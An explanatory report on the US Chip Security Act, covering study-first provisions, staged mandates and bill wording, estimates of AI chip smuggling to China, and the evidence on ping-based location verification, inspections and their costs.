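# Study-First Provisions and Staged Mandates in AI Chip Security Bills

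## Chip export rules and four ways to tie a mandate to evidence

A study-first provision in a law requires the government to finish an assessment before a new duty begins. Legislators use one when they want to require a technology but do not yet know whether it works. The US Congress has faced this problem with advanced AI chips since May 2025, when members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require companies that sell such chips abroad to have some way of detecting whether the chips have gone to China or another forbidden destination. Part of the debate since then has been about whether to study detection methods before requiring them, or to require them first and study improvements later.

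### Licences and diversion

An AI data-centre chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The best-known chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, including the A100, the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell family. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of the chips. The bills use the term "covered integrated circuit product", shortened here to "covered chip", for an advanced AI chip or a computer that contains one.

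The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. It decides which goods need a licence for which destinations and buyers, and grants or refuses those licences. It has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, BIS (2023) said it aimed to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a wider purpose of limiting the computing power, or "compute", that Chinese companies can get for building frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

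BIS has loosened some export rules and tightened others. In January 2026 it published a rule in the Federal Register under which it would review applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In November it began to require licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded many buyers headquartered in the United States. Quartz (2026) reported BIS guidance from May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it will keep in another country, such as Malaysia.

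Diversion occurs when a chip leaves the legitimate supply chain for a place or user that the rules forbid. Usually a buyer uses a plausible name to purchase the chip in a permitted country, then sends it on. In a Florida case reported by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced a far larger case against a co-founder of Supermicro over servers worth $2.5 billion.

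A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. This was generally legal until BIS restricted large-scale arrangements in November 2026. Because the chips don't move, a location check would find nothing wrong. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a company that may have both smuggled chips and rented them out. Megaspeed, nominally Singaporean, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Either way, Nvidia needed repeated visits to count its customer's chips. Location verification, which checks that an exported chip is where its licence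 says it should be, is supposed to make such questions easier to settle.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

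Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling to China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave about 700,000. The two figures are close, but both rest on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light. Many of the allegations are also still untested in court, and the indictment in the Supermicro case explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China.

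The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 (CNAS 2025), fairly close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. This is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling is therefore a real and large problem, though nobody knows its size to within a factor of two.

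### The four devices

By default, a federal law takes effect on the day it is enacted and stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide for congressional staff, explains that timing clauses override those defaults. Lawmakers who are unsure of their evidence can use such clauses in four main ways. The sample sentences here are invented, and "section 3" stands for an imaginary duty to verify where covered chips are.

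A feasibility assessment is a written judgement on whether a mechanism can work, and at what cost.

> The Secretary shall submit to Congress an assessment of whether exporters can verify the location of covered chips at reasonable cost, and may not issue a rule under section 3 until 90 days after submitting it.

The second half of that sentence makes the clause a study-first provision. Without it, Congress would still get its assessment, but the duty could begin before anybody had read it.

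A pilot phase is a limited trial in the real world, which the law requires before wider use.

> Before issuing a rule under section 3, the Secretary shall test location verification for twelve months on at least 10,000 covered chips in at least three countries.

Officials can write an assessment from documents and interviews. A trial also reveals problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as false alarms or a customer who won't cooperate. But a trial takes longer and needs volunteers, and a mechanism that works on 10,000 chips held by willing customers may still fail on a million.

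With a conditional deadline, Congress sets a date and lets an agency's finding move or cancel it.

> Exporters shall comply with section 3 beginning on January 1, 2028, unless the Secretary determines before that date that no available mechanism is sufficiently accurate, in which case they shall comply beginning on January 1, 2030.

A staged mandate is a law that imposes a duty in steps, with the later steps depending on time, findings or results. Drafters can build one from any mix of assessments, pilots and conditional dates. A conditional date gives exporters a deadline to plan for, but the agency doesn't have to impose the requirement then if the technology isn't ready.

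A sunset clause works at the other end of a law's life.

> Section 3 shall cease to have effect on December 31, 2031.

A sunset clause ends a requirement after a set term unless Congress votes to renew it, but it doesn't stop a bad requirement from taking effect. Killion writes that Congress may use one because it wants an occasion to review the law or because it thinks the need is temporary. Renewal can become a habit. Killion cites a 2015 appeals court opinion noting that Congress had by then renewed one expiring section of the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 security law, seven times. The length of the term is also negotiable. A Senate bill on family carers had a five-year sunset, and the related House bill that became law had a three-year sunset.

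These devices often appear beside a waiver, which is a power to suspend a duty in circumstances that the law describes, such as an emergency or a threat to national security. A waiver does not count as a fifth device because it need not involve evidence.

### The words that decide a clause's force

Small words in the bills determine whether these provisions are binding, mainly by how much discretion they give "the Secretary." This is normally the Secretary of Commerce, for whom BIS does the work.

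"Shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the House, adds that "may not" prohibits an action rather than giving permission to refrain from it. "The Secretary shall assess location verification and may require it" guarantees a study and leaves the mandate optional. Swapping "shall" and "may" in that sentence would guarantee the mandate and leave the study optional.

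Even "shall" does not always create a strict requirement. *The Many Uses of Shall* (2022), an essay on drafting, calls it the most important and most misused word in the field. The essay quotes a Maryland appeals court that found in 1982 that dismissing a case was not a mandatory sanction and that the trial judge had some discretion.

"Not later than" sets only the latest date for action, so a Secretary who must act "not later than one year after enactment" may act in the first week. Rehman (2026) relies on this reading in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finding the bill's time limits far too long and urging the public to press Commerce to act well before they expire. The phrase doesn't specify what happens if the agency is late. Killion observes that a ban may achieve little without a means of enforcement, and the same applies to a deadline. A deadline is more effective if the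 law attaches a consequence to missing it, such as a default rule taking effect.

The phrase "if the Secretary determines" makes a mandate depend on an official's decision, and the effect of inaction depends on the wording. Under a rule that exporters must comply "if the Secretary determines that a reliable mechanism exists", they have no duty to comply until the agency makes that determination. If they must instead comply "unless the Secretary determines that no reliable mechanism exists", the duty applies even if the agency does nothing, although the technical judgement is the same. A drafter can reduce the effect of delay by adding that the Secretary *shall* make the determination by a certain date.

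The phrase "to the extent consistent with" makes the scope of a duty depend on something else. A bill might direct the Secretary to require location verification "to the extent consistent with the assessment". If the assessment finds that only the newest chips can support verification, the duty covers only those chips. If it finds that nothing works, little or nothing may be left of the duty. Whoever writes the assessment therefore helps determine what the mandate requires. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 uses a similar but looser phrase, "to the maximum extent practicable", which requires as much as can be done and lets the Secretary judge how much that is.

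### Two ways of getting it wrong

A premature mandate is a duty that takes effect before there is evidence that the required mechanism works at the needed scale and cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, made this complaint about the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If the association is right, exporters would have to either give up lawful sales or install a mechanism that satisfies the wording of the law but catches no smugglers. BIS staff could spend their time on false alarms. Officials might also approve riskier exports because they believed they could trace the chips afterwards, in which case the mandate would make diversion worse.

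Diversion can also continue while a legislature waits for proof. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on the present scale without technical help. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China, or 40,000 a month, with a range of about 16,000 to 107,000 a month. At the median rate, nearly half a million more would reach China during a one-year study. The delay itself would account for fewer than that, since no mechanism would stop every shipment and a rule on new exports would not affect chips already abroad. Epoch AI also notes that recent prosecutions may have reduced the flow. But smuggled chips remain usable for years, and a later law would not recover them.

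Let *p* be the chance that the mechanism works, *H* the harm it would prevent during the time a study takes, and *C* the cost of imposing it if it doesn't work. Studying first means going without the mechanism in the meantime, which allows an average harm of *p* × *H*. Requiring it at once has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Studying first is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is larger than *p* × *H*. This assumes that the study gets the right answer and that Congress acts on it, and either may fail. People who agree about the smuggling can still disagree about the bill because they estimate *p* differently.

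Unfortunately, the people best placed to know *p* are the ones who would have to comply. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia belongs to the association that called the requirements potentially infeasible. Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Still, it is a reason to care who carries out a study and whether they can compel firms to answer.

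The choice also need not be all-or-nothing, because a requirement could be premature for one kind of "chip security mechanism" and overdue for another. In the bills, the term can mean a signal from the chip, and in the later drafts it can also mean an on-site inspection or a company's signed statement. Inspections need no new technology.

### How a bill changes on its way to becoming law

"The Chip Security Act" is the name of several different texts. The word "Act" does not mean that any of them is law.

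When a member of Congress introduces a bill, it gets a number that begins with H.R. in the House of Representatives or S. in the Senate. Supporters often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. The Chip Security Act is H.R. 3447 in the House, where Republican Bill Huizenga leads it with Foster, and S. 1705 in the Senate, where Republican Tom Cotton leads it. The two versions can come to differ, since a change to one does not change the other.

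The bill then normally goes to a committee that specialises in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) outline of procedure. The committee may "mark up" the text, which means debating and voting on amendments. One kind of amendment, a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill but keeps its number, so a requirement can become a study, or the reverse, under the same title. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman points out that the deadlines in that version are longer than those in the text of May 2025, so any claim about what the bill requires needs to give the date of the version it describes.

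To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical words. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and CRS notes that Congress rarely overrides a veto. Many bills never get that far on their own, so sponsors try to attach them to a larger bill, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. The NDAA can include provisions that have little to do with defence. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the version that the House passed on 22 July 2026 includes a measure on voter eligibility.

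The text could change again if it is attached to the NDAA, because negotiators have to merge the House and Senate versions and can rewrite a measure as they add it. By October there were two versions of the 2027 bill, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the final package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported from Politico. Two days later McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, judged that Congress was likely to pass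 three export-control measures by the end of the year.

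## What is known about whether exported chips can be located

Whether a chip-tracking mandate is premature depends largely on *p*, the chance that the mechanism works. Most of the debate about *p* is about ping-based location verification, which estimates how far a chip is from a server by timing the chip's reply. The physics is simple, and Nvidia already offers software that uses it. There is much less public evidence on how often the method would wrongly flag honest customers or fail to catch dishonest ones when used on hundreds of thousands of chips.

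### How a ping locates a chip

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Singapore pings a chip and the reply arrives 10 ms later, the message and reply together travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so this chip isn't in China. More generally, a round trip of *t* ms means that the chip is within 100 × *t* km of the server.

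That is only an upper limit. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a slow reply can come from a chip in the next city. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, illustrates this with ping times between real data centres. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 ms to reach Osaka, which gives a limit of 933 km and rules out China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance. A circle with that radius around Osaka covers most of China and all of Japan, so a chip that replied that slowly might be in Shanghai, or in Tokyo on a very slow connection.

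Some routes are too slow to help locate a chip. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A round trip of 356 ms gives a limit of 35,600 km by the formula above, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart.

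A working system therefore needs many servers and some knowledge of local traffic. An undated technical note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. The operator rents or installs "landmark" servers in known places, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping each other to measure how long messages really take in each region.
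3. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmarks.
4. The chip proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. Most AI chips can't manage the exchange alone, so the server's ordinary processor passes the signed messages on.
5. Several landmarks each ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay.
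6. Each landmark's fastest time gives a circle, and the chip should be where the circles overlap.
7. The operator repeats the measurement over hours or days and investigates only if the suspicious readings persist.

The second step, measuring real traffic, shrinks the circles but assumes that the chip has a typical connection. Without it, the operator has to assume that every message travelled at full speed, which makes the circles so large that many chips that really are outside China can't be shown to be. IAPS tried an even more cautious version, using the speed of light in a vacuum, and guessed from "a moderate amount of experimentation" that such chips might fail more than half the time. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the location-checking company GeoComply and an advocacy group, claims that it is physically impossible to make a chip look closer to a server than it is. That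 is nearly true of the large circles but less true of the small ones, because a chip with an unusually fast connection could appear closer than a typical one at the same distance.

### What the tests have covered

The published accuracy figures come mainly from research on locating ordinary computers. According to the technical note, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. IAPS also cites Ma and colleagues (2023), who achieved a median error below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage.

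An error of 100 km is good enough for most export control, although it could not distinguish a chip in Gdansk, Poland, from one in Kaliningrad, Russia. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, but the smuggling cases run mostly through Southeast Asia, where accuracy may be lower. The note says that accuracy in the permitted countries "requires empirical validation". Combining several distances into one location is also a research problem, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). One approach uses past measurements from each landmark to estimate the most likely location.

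Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, showing that an existing AI chip can prove its identity and answer a timed message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the researchers used servers from Google's cloud service as landmarks, which suggests that an operator could rent much of the network instead of building it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives the number of chips or an error rate, so BIS can't estimate from them how many false alarms to expect.

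In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relayed a claim by two Reuters sources that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft. If so, a company can track a large fleet of chips. But Alphabet designs the chips, runs the buildings and wants the tracking to succeed, none of which is true of a smuggler's customer.

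### Chips that do not answer

A chip must have power and a network connection to answer a ping. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or warehousing. This gap is serious because chips often change hands at that stage. Pings would also have done little to settle the Megaspeed case if, as Nvidia says, the missing chips were in warehouses.

A missing signal isn't good evidence of smuggling, because even installed chips may send no signal for innocent reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that some data centres deliberately have no outside connection and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

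The system would probably not locate a smuggled chip in Shanghai directly, because the buyer would keep it off the landmarks' network. It would work by elimination instead. Honest owners would clear most of their chips, and BIS or the exporter would have to ask about the rest. Whether this is feasible at scale depends on how many chips remain. If there were a million chips abroad and 5 per cent of those with honest owners failed the check, about 50,000 would need explaining. That may be easier than it sounds, since chips in the same building share a connection and would tend to fail together, so one visit could clear thousands of them. But nobody can say how many visits BIS would need without trying the system in the countries concerned.

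BIS would also need to know which chips should respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald observe that BIS's export records show what companies have shipped over time but not which chips each site now holds. They and IAPS suggest a central registry of chips and their owners.

CSIS worries that owners could also fake a chip's location by using virtual private networks or other intermediaries. By itself this shouldn't work against a timing test, because an extra stop adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. But the test depends on the secret key staying in the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead, and matched chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

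IAPS concludes that sophisticated adversaries could probably get around a timing system but that most companies would not risk trying. It compares the system to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. This is a fair defence of using the method to help investigators, but a weaker one if officials treat a passed check as proof of a chip's location.

### Inspections and signed statements

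The later versions of the Chip Security Act also allow on-site audits and company attestations, which here means signed statements rather than the process by which a chip proves its identity. Avellar and Grunewald compare pings with several other methods but don't rate signed statements separately. Their rating of export documents is a reasonable guide, since both kinds of document rely on the honesty of whoever fills them in.

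| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Needs a registry and secure storage abroad |
| Ping-based verification | Novel | High | Chips in transit or storage |
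| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Forgery and hidden ownership |

The ratings are the authors' own. A "high" for a method that nobody has yet used in export control is really a forecast.

The high rating for inspections also needs qualification. Inspectors check the serial numbers on servers against a list, usually for a random sample. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the defendants prepared for inspections by setting out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers, when the real servers were already in China, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials in advance and make sure that the machines run. Inspectors could also verify a powered-up chip's identity using its secret key instead of relying on a sticker.

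Even a perfect inspection shows only where chips are that day. GeoComply cites a December 2025 report by the news site The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in other countries before somebody dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Pings are better at catching this because the chips would stop responding soon after the inspectors left. Each method makes up for the other's weaknesses fairly well, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

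Random returns are a cheaper way to detect missing chips, and they cover chips in storage too. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a customer's chips had gone to China, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Removing a few chips might not be very disruptive, since data centres already replace faulty ones. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 GPUs a year. But embassies would need storage space and staff who can recognise a fake.

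Signed statements are feasible because they cost almost nothing and scale to any number of chips. They may also influence an established company that has a lot to lose from lying to BIS, but they would do little against a shell company that plans to disappear after the sale. A law that accepted statements alone would hardly be technically premature, because it would not depend on any technology, but it might not catch many smugglers.

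### Cost and time

CSIS estimates that location verification would require updating firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, for under $1 million, and running 100 to 500 landmark servers for $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSIS gives no source for these figures, but Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the same annual range. Avellar and Grunewald repeat the range in 2026 and cite the 2024 IAPS paper.

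The higher range now in circulation can't be traced further, because the IAPS paper has different numbers. It estimates "several dozen" landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It describes these prices as "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations". At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run. The paper's figure of under $1 million covers setting up and maintaining the whole system for several years, not just the firmware. The higher range assumes more servers and a much higher price for each, and the 2024 paper does not explain either change.

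Avellar and Grunewald's paper is also an IAPS publication, so these estimates are not independent, and nearly all the public cost evidence comes from one think tank that favours the technology. Still, the conclusion that the servers used to locate chips are cheap seems robust, since even $12.5 million a year is half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

The estimates leave out most of the labour. CSIS mentions audits, incident-handling procedures and coordination between engineers, lawyers and sales staff, but does not estimate their cost. Someone would also have to investigate chips that fail a location check. CSIS says designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, but that figure is for a whole new chip and is little guide to the cost of adding a location check to an existing one.

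Forecasts of the time needed vary more, from months to years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald include pings among the methods possible in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. CSIS says that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. Much of this disagreement is about whether new firmware would be enough. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that he didn't think location verification would be much work for Nvidia, because the necessary hardware is already on the chips. If he is right, the two-to-three-year design cycle mostly doesn't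 apply, though strong protection against tampering might still need new hardware.

### What companies have said and done

Public claims that exported chips could be located predate the bill. In May 2025 Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for locating chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. AI Frontiers reported the same month that Nvidia had acknowledged it was technically feasible to develop a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location.

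Trade associations called for a technical review in July 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that supports the bill, they also insisted that companies validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The group reasonably calls this a Catch-22, because a company can't show that something works worldwide until it has deployed it worldwide. But a pilot phase would provide some evidence without requiring worldwide deployment.

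*Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes optional Nvidia software that customers could install to monitor their chips' performance. The software would also estimate the chips' location from the delay in reaching servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but not yet released it. In another copy of the report, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a company official says the newer Blackwell chips have stronger identity checks than earlier generations, for which Nvidia was still examining options. The difference matters for a mandate because many of the chips in the smuggling cases are older models.

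The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the bill in a statement on 3 March 2026, about three months after that report. It objected to "blanket mandates" for "on-chip mechanisms" and warned that customers abroad would lose trust in American chips, but gave no test results, costs or engineering reasons. Calling the mechanisms "untested" was too strong by then, given the H100 prototype and Nvidia's demonstrations, although no public test had come close to the scale of a mandate. The association also did not explain why inspections would be infeasible, though GeoComply had described them as an option under the bill a month earlier. The warning about trust may well be right, but it concerns sales rather than whether the mechanism works.

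In June, however, six other companies signed a letter backing the bill, according to the NBC News report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). The companies specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technologies, which is relevant expertise, particularly as pings can't follow a chip in transit. They might also gain business from a mandate, just as chip makers might lose it. The letter is better evidence that companies are willing to sell tracking services than that those services would catch a determined smuggler.

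Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia appeared in MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, the magazine said the admission went further than anything Nvidia had made public. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because Nvidia had already called location telemetry feasible and then built a tool that provides it. It is also unclear whether "We can do this" meant that Nvidia could ping every chip it exports or only that it could comply with the bill, which also accepts the inspections Nvidia already carries out. Foster's account is evidence against the claim that compliance is impossible, but it gives no failure rates.

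The strongest evidence of scale so far comes from Nvidia, which announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require its location tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, notes that BIS audits will use the records and that Bloomberg saw the measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, so its price should not deter smaller customers.

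This is strong evidence that the software can run on a large number of chips. But 100,000 is fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported, and the customers covered so far installed the tool before Nvidia required it, so they had little reason to deceive it. The figure is also the number of chips the tool covers, not the number it has located correctly. The requirement applies only to companies that rent out computing power, so it would reach a business like Megaspeed but not a fake property company that buys servers and ships them on.

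Nvidia should soon have much better evidence than anyone has published, including data on how often honest neoclouds in Malaysia or Thailand fail the check and how long it takes to find out why. It has no obligation to publish it. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an assessment that would begin on the day of enactment. That assessment would be far more useful if the Secretary could obtain Nvidia's records.

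## The Chip Security Act in 2025: location checks required before the study

The bill that Huizenga and his co-sponsors introduced in May 2025 gave the government six months to make location verification compulsory, without assessing it first, and a year to study what else to add. By August, the sponsors had extended the six-month deadline to a year and agreed to accept inspections, but the requirement still didn't depend on the study.

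### The bill as introduced

Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats. The texts are almost identical, except that the Senate bill has the Secretary of Commerce carry out the study with the Secretary of Defense, and the House bill leaves Defense out.

The sponsors presented the bill partly as a way to sell more chips. Its opening statement of purpose suggests that better detection could bring more countries "streamlined and larger shipments". Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) that the Trump administration had just rescinded a Biden-era rule on the worldwide flow of AI chips without announcing a replacement, and that Trump was in the Middle East that week announcing deals to send chips there.

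If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, these would have been its deadlines:

1. By 30 June 2027, 180 days after enactment, the Secretary must require every covered chip to have a mechanism for location verification before export. By the same date, the Secretary must require exporters to tell BIS promptly of any "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has suffered tampering.
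2. By 1 January 2028, the Secretary must finish assessing what "additional mechanisms, if any" to add, and report the results to Congress.
3. Within two years of finishing the assessment, the Secretary must make the additional mechanisms judged appropriate compulsory. If the assessment took the full year, the last possible date would be 1 January 2030.
4. By 1 January 2029, and then once a year for three years, the Secretary must review newly developed mechanisms and recommend any loosening of export rules that they would justify.

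The location requirement would also have applied before anyone re-exported a chip from one foreign country to another or transferred it to a new user in the same country. A Malaysian company that had bought chips before the law passed would have needed to add location verification to them before reselling them. The requirement would therefore have reached some chips already abroad, though not those whose owners were ignoring export rules.

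Cotton's office explained in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) that the additional mechanisms had a longer timetable because a new generation of chips takes years to develop. Foster had made a similar distinction before the bill was introduced, telling Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that he wanted rules to track chips and rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Blocking startup would be more complex than tracking. The introduced bill likewise requires what the sponsors thought was ready and leaves the harder methods for study.

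For the additional mechanisms, this is a strong study-first provision. The Secretary does not have to require any of them until the assessment is complete, or even then unless one seems appropriate. Because the two years run from completion, a late assessment would delay the requirement and an abandoned one would prevent it. The location verification requirement does not depend on the assessment. The bill also has no pilot phase or sunset clause, so that requirement would have stayed in force after the annual reviews ended.

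### How much "feasible and appropriate" protects

The bill's only safeguard against requiring location verification too early is that the Secretary must require it "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". GeoComply and its co-author, who supported the bill, argued that it prescribed no particular method and that chip makers could adopt any that was technologically feasible. This is a fair reading, and it rules out some bad outcomes. For example, the Secretary couldn't insist on a redesigned chip that nobody had built.

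But the deadline doesn't depend on anyone finding that a feasible technique exists. The phrase limits which techniques the Secretary can choose, but the Secretary must still require one. A Secretary who thought that no technique qualified would have to require location verification without any permitted way to do so. Lawyers could argue either that the order then has no effect or that the Secretary must choose the least bad technique. The bill has no procedure for settling this, and it doesn't make the Secretary publish evidence, consult exporters or ask Congress for more time.

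"Feasible" is also a low standard. For the additional mechanisms, the bill calls for an examination of "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness", so the drafters evidently treated feasibility as separate from the other two. A location check that wrongly flagged a fifth of honest customers would still be feasible. The Secretary might decide that it wasn't "appropriate", but the bill doesn't define that word, and 180 days to choose a technique and write a rule leaves little time for testing.

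The words "on such date of enactment" make the protection depend on when the bill passes. As far as is known, in May 2025 Nvidia had not shown anyone outside the company the location software that Reuters reported that December. By January 2027 it would be hard to argue that nothing was feasible for Nvidia's newer chips, since the company's tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That argument would be easier for older chips, or for a smaller chip maker with no such tool. The bill's requirement applies to "any" covered chip, so it treats all of these cases the same way.

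The phrase therefore protects exporters from a demand they cannot meet, but gives them little protection from a premature mandate, which a company may be able to obey. The bill also doesn't require anyone to find out later whether the mandate was a mistake. The annual reviews compare new mechanisms with the additional ones, and no clause requires the Secretary to tell Congress how well location verification is working.

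### What the study had to cover

The assessment was much more rigorous than the location requirement. It had to examine:

- ways to stop people from tampering with a chip or disabling its protections;
- workload verification, which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, such as whether it is training a large AI model;
- ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally, for example by slowing it down or switching it off;
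- any other method the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

The Secretary had to analyse each method's cost, including any loss of performance and new security weaknesses. The analysis also had to cover the likely gain in compliance and detection and how easily someone could tamper with the method. The Secretary also had to estimate the cost of defeating each method "at-scale".

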